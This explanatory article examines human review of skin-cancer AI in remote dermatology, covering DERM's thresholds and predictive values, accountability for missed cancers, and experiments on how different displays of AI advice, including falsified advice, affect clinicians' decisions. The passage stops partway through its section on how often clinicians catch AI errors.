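# Human review of diagnostic AI in remote medicine: skin cancer assessment, missed errors and accountability

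## What is human-in-the-loop diagnosis at a distance?

In human-in-the-loop diagnosis, a person must review, or can change, the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before it affects a patient. In remote medicine, that person is not with the patient and works from images and a written history. The practice is best documented in skin cancer assessment. In store-and-forward teledermatology, staff photograph the skin and take a history, and a dermatologist at another site reviews both later. AI software now often analyses the photographs before the dermatologist sees them, and some English hospitals can discharge a patient on a benign software result alone.

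Dermatology services in England receive more urgent referrals for suspected cancer than any other specialty, about half a million a year according to NHS England's *A teledermatology roadmap*. Most of these patients have something harmless. Much of the English evidence concerns one product, DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. Hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS) have used it since 2020, on more than 250,000 patients according to the company's *DERM Patient Information Leaflet* (2026).

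### From the GP to the biopsy

A patient might show a general practitioner (GP) a mole that has grown over the past few months. If the GP finds it suspicious, they make an urgent referral. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, describes a standard for this pathway under which the patient should have a diagnosis or an all-clear within 28 days. Such patients used to go straight to a consultant dermatologist, but since 2022 hospitals have been able to start with an imaging appointment instead.

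Bradford Teaching Hospitals' patient leaflet *Dermatology Imaging Clinic* (2026) describes the visit. Patients receive a text message with a link to a questionnaire. At the clinic, staff ask about the patient's medical history and the mole, obtain consent for the photographs and the AI assessment, and spend about 20 minutes taking pictures with a smartphone and a dermatoscope. Dermoscopy, the use of this lit magnifying lens against the skin, shows structures beneath the surface that the naked eye misses. A healthcare assistant or clinical photographer can do all of this. A similar leaflet from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, *Teledermatology rapid access clinic*, prepares patients for an appointment where they will not meet a doctor.

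Some patients leave the pathway at this stage. Skin Analytics' *Instructions for Use* (2026) excludes patients under 18 and lesions that are open or ulcerated, under hair, tattoos or scars, beneath a nail, on a palm or sole, or already biopsied by a doctor. If the Bradford staff cannot photograph a lesion with the dermatoscope, the patient sees the dermatology team the same day.

For everyone else, the images go to DERM, which should return a result in less than 20 seconds. The software checks that each picture shows skin and is of the expected type, rejects pictures that are too dark or blurred, and then classifies the lesion. The result can be one of three cancers: melanoma, which can spread to other organs; squamous cell carcinoma, which rarely does; or basal cell carcinoma, the most common and slowest-growing. It can also be one of three less serious conditions that may need treatment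 or monitoring, or "benign".

A benign label ends the urgent referral. The patient receives a letter or call advising them to watch the mole and come back if it changes. In the pathway NICE describes, an NHS dermatologist remotely reviews cases with any other label and decides what to do. In Bradford, the dermatology team instead sees these patients in person the same day and may take a skin sample or remove the mole.

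A pathologist then examines the tissue under a microscope. The result is the best available ground truth, meaning the diagnosis against which researchers score both software and clinicians. Few patients with a benign label have a biopsy, so their "truth" is usually a dermatologist's opinion or the fact that no cancer has turned up since. This can inflate any accuracy figure for the people a service sends home.

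### What the remote reader does without

A dermatologist in the room can press a lump or feel that a patch is rough. In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023) followed DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk and found that it had labelled two melanoma deposits benign. Both lay under skin that looked normal, so the camera had nothing to record, though a dermatologist might have felt something there. Reviewers of the cases concluded that these lesions had never been suitable for the service.

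Losing the full-body examination matters more. In *Outcomes of Risk-Stratified Face-to-Face and Teledermoscopy Pathways for Skin Lesion Referrals*, Eid, Elaribi and colleagues (2026) looked at 201 patients whom a consultant in Newport, Wales, examined in person. The consultant found 25 lesions that nobody had referred, and 24 of them were skin cancers, mostly basal cell carcinomas. These patients were older and at higher risk than those the service assessed from photographs, so the rate would not apply to every clinic. In an earlier study, *Identification of Incidental Skin Cancers Among Adults Referred to Dermatologists*, looking only at the referred lesion would also have missed 21.7% of the malignant ones. Chelsea and Westminster assesses only the lesion that the GP identified, so even accurate software would miss a cancer elsewhere on the patient's skin.

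Clinic staff record the patient's history, but DERM does not use it. Skin Analytics lists age, the lesion's position and any change in it among the facts that play no part in the classification. So the mole's growth, which prompted the patient to see the GP, does not affect the AI's result. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study, describes DERM as taking the clinical history into account, but the manufacturer's own account is the safer guide. A remote dermatologist does receive the history, which is one of the better arguments for having a human reader, though a written history does not allow follow-up questions.

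Finally, the reviewer depends on someone else for image quality. People readily ignore a blurred edge, a ruler or a surgeon's ink mark in a photograph, but *Artificial intelligence and skin cancer* (Wei, Tada and colleagues, 2024) reports that these alter the predictions of image classifiers. Failure to get a usable image seems rare in a well-run clinic. In a London trial of DERM, staff captured dermoscopic images of 843 out of 867 lesions, and 837 of those images passed the quality check (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*). The choice of camera is a subtler problem. *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, another DERM study, found only moderate agreement between the software's outputs on images from different devices, which is why the company approves specific combinations of phone and lens.

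Remote diagnosis can still be accurate. *Teledermatology vs. Face-to-Face Dermatology for the Diagnosis of Melanoma* (López-Pardo Rico, Ginarte Val and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies in which the share of melanomas caught ranged from 6.8%, for an automated phone app, to 100%, for a dermatologist reading dermoscopic images. Adding dermoscopy generally helped. The range is too wide for a single accuracy figure to describe teledermatology as a whole.

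### From photograph to instruction

DERM's core is a convolutional neural network, the standard kind of program for classifying images over the past decade. The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers that encode the colour of each pixel. Its first layer slides small grids of weights across the picture and produces maps of where simple patterns occur, such as an edge or a change of colour. Later layers combine those maps into larger patterns, and the last layer produces one number, z, for each class of lesion. A common final step, the softmax function, converts these numbers into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

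score for class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)]

The network learns the patterns during training from thousands of images with known diagnoses, rather than having people write them in. After each batch of images, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that the correct class scores higher. A score therefore measures how closely an image resembles the training images, and it may not equal the patient's actual chance of having cancer.

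People choose the thresholds that turn scores into an action. Thomas and colleagues describe DERM as labelling a lesion with the most dangerous diagnosis whose threshold it crosses, even if a harmless one is more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lesion scores 0.80 for seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless scaly patch) and 0.12 for melanoma, and that the threshold for melanoma is 0.10. DERM would label the lesion melanoma. A dermatologist who sees "possible melanoma" therefore can't assume that the software scored melanoma as the most likely diagnosis.

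Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test or reader flags, and specificity is the share of non-cancers that it clears. Lowering the melanoma threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Marsden and colleagues, several of whom worked for Skin Analytics, ran the same 789 lesions through DERM at two settings. The first gave 91.0% sensitivity and 83.2% specificity. The second, which live services were using at the time, gave 94.0% and 73.3%. The live setting caught 63 of the 67 cancers instead of 61, and one of the two extra cancers was a melanoma, but false alarms rose from 121 to 193. Deciding whether two more detected cancers justify 72 more false alarms requires a judgement about patients and clinic time, which more training data will not settle. Skin Analytics now aims by default for 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma and 90% for basal cell carcinoma,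 and a hospital can agree different settings with the company.

### Ten thousand referrals

This example assumes 10,000 urgent referrals, of which 6% are cancer, and an AI with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity. These figures are round but realistic. The cancer rate among urgent referrals was 6.5% in 2019/20 according to Marsden and colleagues, and is about 8% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma alone according to NHS England, so 6% may be low. The newer of the two DERM versions used in Birmingham and West Suffolk cleared 70% to 73% of benign lesions.

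| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 570 | 2,820 | 3,390 |
| AI clears | 30 | 6,580 | 6,610 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are truly free of cancer. Here it is 6,580 divided by 6,610, or about 99.5%. Skin Analytics (2026) gave the same figure to the press, saying that DERM "correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". In the table the software misses one cancer in 20, but a reader could easily take that statement to mean that it misses one in 200.

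The 30 people whose cancers were missed make up 0.5% of those cleared and 5% of those with cancer. The 0.5% is small mainly because cancer is uncommon among referrals. A service that discharged all 10,000 patients without looking at them would be right 94% of the time. An AI that missed half the cancers (300) but cleared the same 6,580 healthy people would still have a negative predictive value of 95.6%.

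Negative predictive value also depends on which patients are in the sample. Earnshaw and colleagues found a value of only 85% at a hospital in Salford, although DERM's sensitivity there was 95.3%. They counted only lesions that were biopsied, and by their figures about 42% of these were cancers, which lowered the value. Specificity among these lesions was only 21%, because nearly all had looked suspicious enough to cut out, and this lowered the value further. The same software can therefore have a negative predictive value of 85% for biopsied lesions and 99.5% for a whole referral queue.

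The 30 missed cancers should be compared with the number human readers would miss. In the London trial, experienced teledermatologists caught 97.0% of cancers, and at that rate they would miss 18 of the 600. However, the trial included only 67 cancers, and the difference between the dermatologists and DERM at its live setting was only two lesions.

### Where the human stands

Whether anyone finds the 30 in time depends on the clinician's place in the service, and there are four main possibilities.

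A clinician can assess a case with the AI's label on screen beside the images and the patient's history. The clinician decides every case, and so can catch both missed cancers and false alarms. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. Earnshaw and colleagues worry about this because the label that Salford's dermatologists saw matched the biopsy exactly in only 28.6% of cases, although a low match rate is expected from software that reports the worst plausible diagnosis. Clinicians can also discount correct advice, which researchers call under-reliance.

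Under full checking, the AI assesses each case first and a clinician reviews every result before it takes effect. Sherwood Forest Hospitals' *Teledermatology and DERM* describes such a service, in which a dermatologist also looks at the images and decides whether the patient needs to come in. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, hospital dermatologists reviewed the cases that DERM had flagged, while a consultant working with Skin Analytics did a second read (a clinician's check of a case the AI has already assessed) of those it had cleared. These second readers overturned between 36% and 49% of the proposed discharges. The reviewer is the one who can catch a cancer the AI missed, but only by looking at the image as carefully as if the AI had not labelled it. This takes specialist time and money, and NICE lists an extra £17 per case for Skin Analytics' own second reader.

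Checking only some of the AI's assessments limits the cost of review. In its *Information for the public*, NICE says it wants a professional to check DERM's assessments of black or brown skin, and data from Birmingham and West Suffolk show why. Of the 8,571 lesions there with confirmed outcomes, staff had recorded the two darkest skin types for only 94, and only one of those was any of the three main cancers, a basal cell carcinoma. The AI's result stands in every case not selected for checking, so whoever writes the selection rule decides in advance which errors a reviewer could catch.

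The last possibility is autonomous use, in which the AI's output decides the next step and people monitor the service as a whole. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites where those with a benign result went home without a clinician's review. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 18 NHS trusts in South East England are now adopting the approach. By the ordinary definition, a person is in the loop only for the patients the AI flags. A dermatologist still sees those patients and can correct the 2,820 false alarms. Only the patients themselves can catch the 30 missed cancers, perhaps by noticing that the mole is still growing and going back to the GP. People monitoring the service can spot a pattern of misses and change a threshold or suspend the software, which protects later patients.

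### Three senses of accountability

Suppose one of the 30 returns a year later with an advanced melanoma and asks who is accountable. The patient could be asking for an explanation. A dermatologist who discharged the patient can give one, good or bad, such as that the border looked regular and the colour was even. An AI's label is harder to explain because, as Earnshaw and colleagues point out, the dermatologist cannot see how the software reached it. Telling the patient that their melanoma score fell below the threshold explains the rule but not the clinical reason.

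The patient could also be asking who is liable, meaning who must legally pay or face discipline. Skin Analytics disclaims financial and other responsibility for the use of its product and makes a "Pathway Responsible Owner" responsible for deciding how each patient is managed. However, a manufacturer's disclaimer does not bind a court on every point.

Accountability may also mean responsibility for putting things right. NHS England expects services to record each false negative, carry out a full root cause analysis and keep a register of recurring risks. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, a panel of three dermatologists and an AI expert did this work. The manufacturer must also monitor the device once it is in use, which is called post-market surveillance, but Thomas and colleagues note that regulators do not specify which data to collect or how often.

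A hospital or company can meet one of these obligations without meeting the others. A hospital might compensate the patient but leave the threshold unchanged, or the company might adjust the threshold without anyone explaining the original result. Unlike the other two, correction also requires the service to learn that the cancer existed. If a different hospital finds the melanoma, the diagnosis may never reach the records of the hospital that sent the all-clear.

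## How is the AI's advice shown, and does the display change the doctor's decision?

Software designers can show a dermatologist the same AI scores for a flagged lesion as a single word, a list of percentages, a coloured map or a written explanation. Experiments show that the format affects how often doctors change their minds. A list of probabilities has helped doctors name the right diagnosis. Explanations have raised doctors' trust and confidence more reliably than their diagnostic accuracy, and no display tested so far clearly protects doctors from being misled when the AI is wrong.

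### One lesion, six displays

Suppose again that the AI scores a lesion 0.80 for seborrhoeic keratosis, 0.12 for melanoma, 0.05 for an ordinary mole and 0.03 for basal cell carcinoma. It could show the doctor any of these six displays.

| Display | What the reader would see | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Single label | "Melanoma" | Know the rule that picked the label |
| Probability for each diagnosis | Seborrhoeic keratosis 80%, melanoma 12%, mole 5%, basal cell carcinoma 3% | Weigh a likely harmless diagnosis against an unlikely dangerous one |
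| Malignancy score | 15% | Decide what score justifies a biopsy |
| Similar past images | Photographs of earlier lesions with their diagnoses | Judge whether the resemblance matters |
| Heat map | The lesion with some areas coloured | Work out what in those areas counted |
| Written explanation | A few sentences about border and colour | Check each statement against the image |

DERM gives a single label, and its rule favours the more severe diagnosis, so this lesion would be labelled melanoma. The label doesn't show how close the case was, because melanoma scores of 0.12 and 0.95 produce the same word. The omission hardly matters for sorting patients into queues, but a dermatologist deciding whether to overrule the software would want that information.

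DEXI, from the imaging company Canfield Scientific, gives each lesion a single score from 0 to 10. It has the CE mark required to sell medical devices in the European Union, according to a headline beside Canfield Scientific's *Combining Automated Lesion Risk and Change Assessment Improves Melanoma Detection*. *External Validation and Characterization of a Convolutional Neural Network* (Serra-García, Ferrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three DEXI thresholds on images from 423 high-risk patients in Barcelona. A score of 2 is above the lowest of these thresholds, though it looks reassuring on a scale of 0 to 10. At a threshold of 1.5, DEXI flagged 102 of 117 melanomas and raised false alarms on 775 of 2,878 moles. At 3.5, false alarms fell to about 236, but missed melanomas rose from 15 to 42. Three of the 15 melanomas that scored below 1.5 were already invasive. The study measured only the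 software's accuracy, so it cannot show whether the score would have changed a dermatologist's decision.

To find similar past images, software compares lists of numbers. The network turns each picture into a feature vector, which summarises the patterns it has detected, and the software scores the resemblance between a new lesion a and an archived lesion b by the angle between their vectors:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

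A value near 1 means the network detected much the same patterns in both pictures. Two lesions can share many patterns and still differ in the pattern a dermatologist would look for.

A heat map marks the parts of the picture that most affected a score. The common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the pattern maps in the network's last convolutional layer. For each map, it calculates how much the score for a chosen diagnosis would rise if the map became slightly stronger, and averages this over the whole image to get a weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

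heat map = max(0, w_1A_1 + w_2A_2 + … + w_nA_n)

Here A_k is a pattern map and w_k is its weight. The resulting map shows where in the image the network found evidence, but the reader has to guess what that evidence was. If the lower left of a mole is highlighted and the dermatologist finds an irregular border there, they may naturally assume that the software responded to the border. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda et al., 2024) calls this the interpretability gap and warns that it invites confirmation bias. The review *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* notes that a Grad-CAM map may also cover a broad region instead of a precise structure.

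Written explanations come from two kinds of system. In one, a language model takes the classifier's diagnosis and generates reasons for it, even when the diagnosis is wrong. In the other, developers train the classifier to identify named features first and derive the diagnosis from them.

Commercial products already use several of these displays. Lenoir, Ferrera and colleagues, in *Explainable AI in Dermatology*, list heat maps in Moleanalyzer Pro and a search for similar cases in DermEngine, both meant for dermatologists. The two listed systems that write explanations are meant for patients and are still research projects. The paper also found that developers had done too little testing in live clinics and varied in how openly they described the explanation features.

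### The Vienna experiment

A group led by the Medical University of Vienna ran the first large comparison of displays. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish seven kinds of pigmented lesion, three of them malignant or precancerous. On its own, the network correctly classified 80.3% of a standard set of test images.

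Each test contained 28 dermoscopic images, four for each of seven diagnoses. The reader diagnosed an image unaided, then saw one form of support and answered again. Three forms came from the AI: a probability for each diagnosis, a single probability of malignancy, and a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth listed how often earlier human readers, 511 in all, had chosen each diagnosis.

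| Support | Effect on accuracy | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.6 seconds |
| AI probability for each diagnosis | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI probability of malignancy | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images chosen by AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| Votes of earlier human readers | Improved | 4.5 seconds |

The malignancy score probably failed because readers had to pick one of seven diagnoses, and a single probability of cancer cannot separate a melanoma from a basal cell carcinoma. Tschandl and colleagues accept that such a score might suit a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy. Remote reviewers often make decisions of this kind. The test was fairer to the similar images, which were relevant to the choice among seven diagnoses. Readers spent about three times as long on them as on any other kind of support, and opened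 fewer of them as the tests went on.

Readers were also given no threshold for the malignancy score. On average, they switched between a benign and a malignant answer at a score below 25%, well short of 50%. Dermatologists report similar caution. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* cites a study in which 76% of them would be more likely to biopsy a lesion they thought benign if the AI called it malignant. If the AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% would be no less likely to biopsy it. If dermatologists act as they predict, a false all-clear does less harm when they are already suspicious of the lesion.

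The list of probabilities let readers partly disagree with the AI. Those who kept a diagnosis that the AI had not ranked first had usually chosen its second or third option. Readers switched to the AI's top-ranked diagnosis more often when its probability was much higher than the next one. A service that shows only a diagnosis leaves out these probabilities, even though the network has already calculated them.

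Less experienced readers gained more from the support, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.18). Beginners changed 26.0% of their answers after seeing the probabilities, while readers with more than ten years' experience changed 14.7%. The researchers treated a fast answer as a confident one. The support raised experts' accuracy by 13.4 points when they had answered slowly, but made no detectable difference when they had answered quickly.

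The paper concludes that experts who feel confident should ignore the AI or not use it. But the expert group had only 15 readers, and speed is an indirect measure of confidence. If experts followed this rule, the AI also could not help them catch a melanoma they had quickly and wrongly dismissed.

Two smaller tests came closer to remote practice. In one, readers diagnosed dermoscopic photographs that high-risk patients in Queensland had taken of their own skin. With the AI's probabilities, the least experienced readers reached expert level, but the set included no melanomas. In the other, 11 doctors reassessed lesions they had examined in person months earlier, without knowing they had met the patients before. Surgeons had since removed the lesions. After seeing the AI's probabilities, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, and the paper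 reports no increase in cancers left in place.

### When the researchers falsified the advice

In a later round with 155 readers, the Vienna group tested what happens when the AI is wrong. Each test included seven images with the network's real probabilities, two with altered probabilities, and eight of the patients' own photographs. For those two altered images, if the network had favoured the correct diagnosis, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Readers again answered before and after seeing the advice.

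Compared with the same reader's unaided answers, the median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5% with genuine advice and fell by 6.3% with falsified advice. The fall means that doctors gave up correct diagnoses for wrong ones. This happened at every level of experience, including among the 14 readers with more than ten years of practice.

The loss may be a different size in a clinic. The experiment could understate it because random wrong diagnoses are sometimes absurd and easy to dismiss, while real errors more often involve lesions that resemble the wrong diagnosis. It could also overstate the loss because the falsified numbers kept the high probability that the network had given to the correct answer, while a network often gives a lower probability to its genuine mistakes. The experiment therefore shows that experts can be misled, but it doesn't measure how often they would be.

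Tschandl and colleagues did not establish whether an explanation would reduce the harm. A doctor who could see why the AI suggested a diagnosis might notice that the reason was bad.

The group's own use of heat maps suggests that explanations can help people learn. After studying the maps at leisure, the researchers found that the network gave more weight to the surrounding skin when it predicted actinic keratosis, a precancerous patch caused by sun exposure. They turned this finding into a clue that people could check by eye, telling 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion. The students' accuracy on that diagnosis rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, though practice could account for part of the gain because they took the same test twice.

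### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

To make AI diagnoses easier to interpret, Chanda's group built software that uses dermatologists' own criteria. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images with features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge of a lesion. The software learned to detect these features and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two. It names the detected features on screen and outlines them on the lesion.

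In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and moles in three phases: unaided, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the prediction alone, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was small enough to be chance, but clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher, and their trust in the software about 18% higher, than with the prediction alone.

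Greater trust in the AI is useful only if clinicians trust it less when it is likely to be wrong, and in this study they did not. They rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 when the AI's reported certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low. They agreed with 63% of its wrong predictions before seeing explanations and 67.9% afterwards. The increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped clinicians spot the errors. Some of the images the AI got wrong may have been so difficult that clinicians would have misjudged them unaided.

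*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a follow-up by Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), did find a gain. Balanced accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations. Each reader saw 16 images, so the 2.8-point gain amounts to less than half an image per person. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. All of them saw the images first with the prediction and then again with the explanation, so the second look itself may have helped. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, which makes them less likely to recall their first answers but doesn't rule out a benefit from looking twice.

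The designers had also changed the display between the two studies. The earlier software listed every feature it detected, including low-confidence ones, while the later version showed only those with the highest confidence. The researchers suspect that the longer list confused people. But the later classifier was also more accurate, so the effect of the shorter list remains uncertain.

The 2025 study used eye tracking to measure more directly how closely dermatologists checked the images. When shown only the AI's prediction, they made an average of 14.2 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) if they agreed with it and 19.6 if they disagreed. A fixation lasted about 0.3 seconds, so they looked for less than two seconds longer when they disagreed, and this extra checking doesn't help when they make the same mistake as the AI. Adding explanations raised the averages to 16.7 and 22.7, but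 on images where the AI was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the two displays.

The evidence from other kinds of medical imaging has a similar gap. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counted 33 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected trust, and 24 of them found a benefit. Only six measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

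### Four displays for the public and for physicians

The largest recent comparison, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. It appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

Participants saw one of four displays: a prediction with the AI's confidence, a heat map, similar images, or an explanation written by the language model GPT-4V. The researchers also randomly assigned them to a human-first or AI-first order. Human-first participants committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. AI-first participants saw the advice with the image, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden.

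Lay people decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but accuracy on the two images the AI got wrong varied considerably with the type of display. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Display | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
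|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written explanations performed better overall because the AI was right five times in six. By these figures, if people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, showing the prediction alone would work better once accuracy fell below about 58%. A service might not notice that its software had fallen below that level on rare lesions, because it could still be accurate on average.

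In one example, the classifier had mistaken an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which was present but was a poor reason to call it melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features. More often, they applied real diagnostic criteria to features that were faint or only partly present, and a lay reader had little chance of noticing this.

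The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at a photograph, without the patient's age or history, and typed as many as three possible diagnoses. The photographs showed 34 skin conditions, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Unaided, the physicians' first answer was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and one of their answers was correct in 16.1%. The AI's help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

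Physicians gained the most from the bare prediction, at 25.8 points, and the least from the written explanation, at 17.7. Zewe also reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT's account of the published study. In the preprint, however, the difference between the two displays could easily be chance (p = 0.268). The evidence supports the view that written explanations added no accuracy beyond the bare prediction, but it is too weak to show that they reduced it.

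Explanations helped physicians judge how far to rely on their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.494 with written explanations and 0.084 without AI. A remote doctor whose confidence tracks accuracy can better decide which patients to call in, so explanations could be useful even where they do not improve diagnoses.

### Did the physicians really resist wrong advice?

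Xu and colleagues report that wrong AI predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, and conclude that expertise protected them. The physicians may instead have had few correct answers to lose. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions, or about 380 in total. If they were as accurate on those images as on the rest, they got only about 44 right before seeing the AI's prediction.

When the AI was wrong, lay people's accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on average, roughly a quarter of its starting level. If the physicians had also lost a quarter of their correct answers, their accuracy would have fallen by less than 3 points, or about 11 answers across the whole group. A study of this size could easily miss a drop that small.

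Accuracy also stays the same when a physician swaps one wrong diagnosis for another. A physician who first typed "eczema" and then copied the AI's incorrect "psoriasis" would score zero both times, even though the AI had changed the decision. A better test would count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis after giving a different one.

In another measure of deference, the researchers called participants deferential if they were right on some images where the AI was right and on none where it was wrong. This definition is hard to interpret for physicians with such low accuracy. Someone with an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would miss two in a row 78% of the time, and three in a row 69% of the time, even if they ignored the AI. The finding that deferential physicians had lower unaided accuracy may therefore come partly from the definition.

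A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task supports the claim better. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, and in both groups those with less dermatology expertise were more often deferential. The definition is still a problem, because less skilled people will miss more images whatever the AI shows them.

The physicians also appear to have discounted good advice. Copying the AI's prediction every time would have given them about 79% accuracy on their first answer, but they reached only about 33%. Their accuracy rose to about 60% when all three answers were counted, which suggests that they often listed the AI's diagnosis second or third. Some of their apparent resistance to the AI's errors may therefore come from relying too little on its advice in general.

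The universities' summaries of the published study differ on this point. According to MIT's summary, clinicians were "not tripped up" by incorrect assistance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, describes an effect that "fades sharply, though not completely" with clinical training. Columbia's description fits the preprint's numbers better. It is also more consistent with the Vienna result, where readers started with 63.6% accuracy, and so had many correct answers to lose, and lost some of them.

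### Who should answer first?

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, because they argue that an early suggestion acts as an anchor. A doctor who has already seen the word "melanoma" looks for signs of melanoma and can no longer say what they would have thought otherwise.

The evidence for the recommendation is thin. Showing written explanations first raised the share of physicians who deferred fully by 19 percentage points. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so the increase represents three or four people. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. For the physicians, the 95% confidence interval ran from 9 percentage points in one direction to 5 in the other, so an effect large enough to matter to a hospital is still possible.

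The study design may also have made showing the AI's advice first look safer than it is. Participants who saw the advice first got a second round without it, in which they could reconsider. A dermatologist working through a queue would normally answer only once, with the AI's result on screen.

The human-first order preserves a record of the doctor's independent opinion, but it does not stop the doctor from abandoning a correct diagnosis after seeing the AI's advice. Every reader in the Vienna experiment committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's probabilities, and the falsified advice still misled them.

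Recording the doctor's unaided answer first takes time. The Vienna readers took 5.6 seconds to answer unaided and another 4.6 seconds once the AI's probabilities appeared. If an AI-first reader could skip the unaided answer, human-first review would add 5.6 seconds per lesion, or nearly 16 hours over 10,000 referrals. A real service would need more time, because these readers were answering an online quiz with no history to read and no letter to write. No study described here compared how long the two orders take in a working clinic.

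Keeping a second reader independent can also conflict with the way a service sorts its patients. A reader who receives only the lesions that DERM has cleared knows the AI's answer before opening the image, even if the label is hidden. To prevent this, the service would have to mix cleared and flagged lesions in one queue and reveal DERM's results after the reader's assessment, which would lose some of the time that sorting had saved.

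One compromise, suggested by Xu and colleagues, is to ask a second clinician for an opinion when the AI's advice significantly changes the first clinician's assessment. This requires the first clinician to record an assessment before seeing the AI's advice. In the Vienna experiment, experts changed about one answer in seven and beginners about one in four. Those images were harder to assess than the cases in an ordinary referral queue, where most lesions are benign, so a real service would probably send fewer cases to a second clinician. The rule would still miss any cancer that the first clinician and the AI both called benign.

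## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong in experiments?

Clinicians notice some of the AI's errors but miss many others. In four studies that recorded clinicians' answers without the AI, those who were right on their own kept their answer in about 65% to 86% of cases when the AI gave wrong advice. But the AI is often wrong on cases that clinicians also get wrong unaided. In each of the three studies where those cases can be included, clinicians gave a correct final answer in fewer than half of the cases the AI got wrong.

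### Two doctors with the same average

Studies of AI in skin cancer usually report how much average accuracy rises. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies and found that AI raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports an 11% improvement in clinicians' accuracy on dermoscopic images. These averages show only the net effect of the wrong answers clinicians corrected and the right answers they changed to wrong ones.

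Suppose two doctors each assess 1,000 lesions and get 800 right unaided (the numbers here are invented). The AI gets 900 right. It is right on 150 of the 200 lesions that each doctor got wrong, and wrong on 50 of the 800 that each doctor got right. The first doctor always copies the AI, gaining 150 correct answers and losing 50. The second doctor accepts 100 of the AI's 150 corrections and keeps all 800 of their own correct diagnoses. Both finish with 900 right, but the first doctor provides no safety check because all 100 of the AI's errors pass through, while the second stops 50 of them.

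Two rates tell these doctors apart:

adoption rate = wrong answers changed to the AI's correct answer / all wrong answers where the AI was correct

keeping rate = correct answers kept / all correct answers where the AI was wrong

Researchers call the adoption rate relative AI reliance and the keeping rate relative self-reliance. A perfect user of AI would score 100% on both. The first doctor scores 100% for adoption and 0% for keeping, and the second scores 67% and 100%. A low adoption rate indicates under-reliance, and a low keeping rate indicates automation bias.

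If clinicians leave their answer alone whenever the AI agrees with it, the two rates also determine the change in average accuracy:

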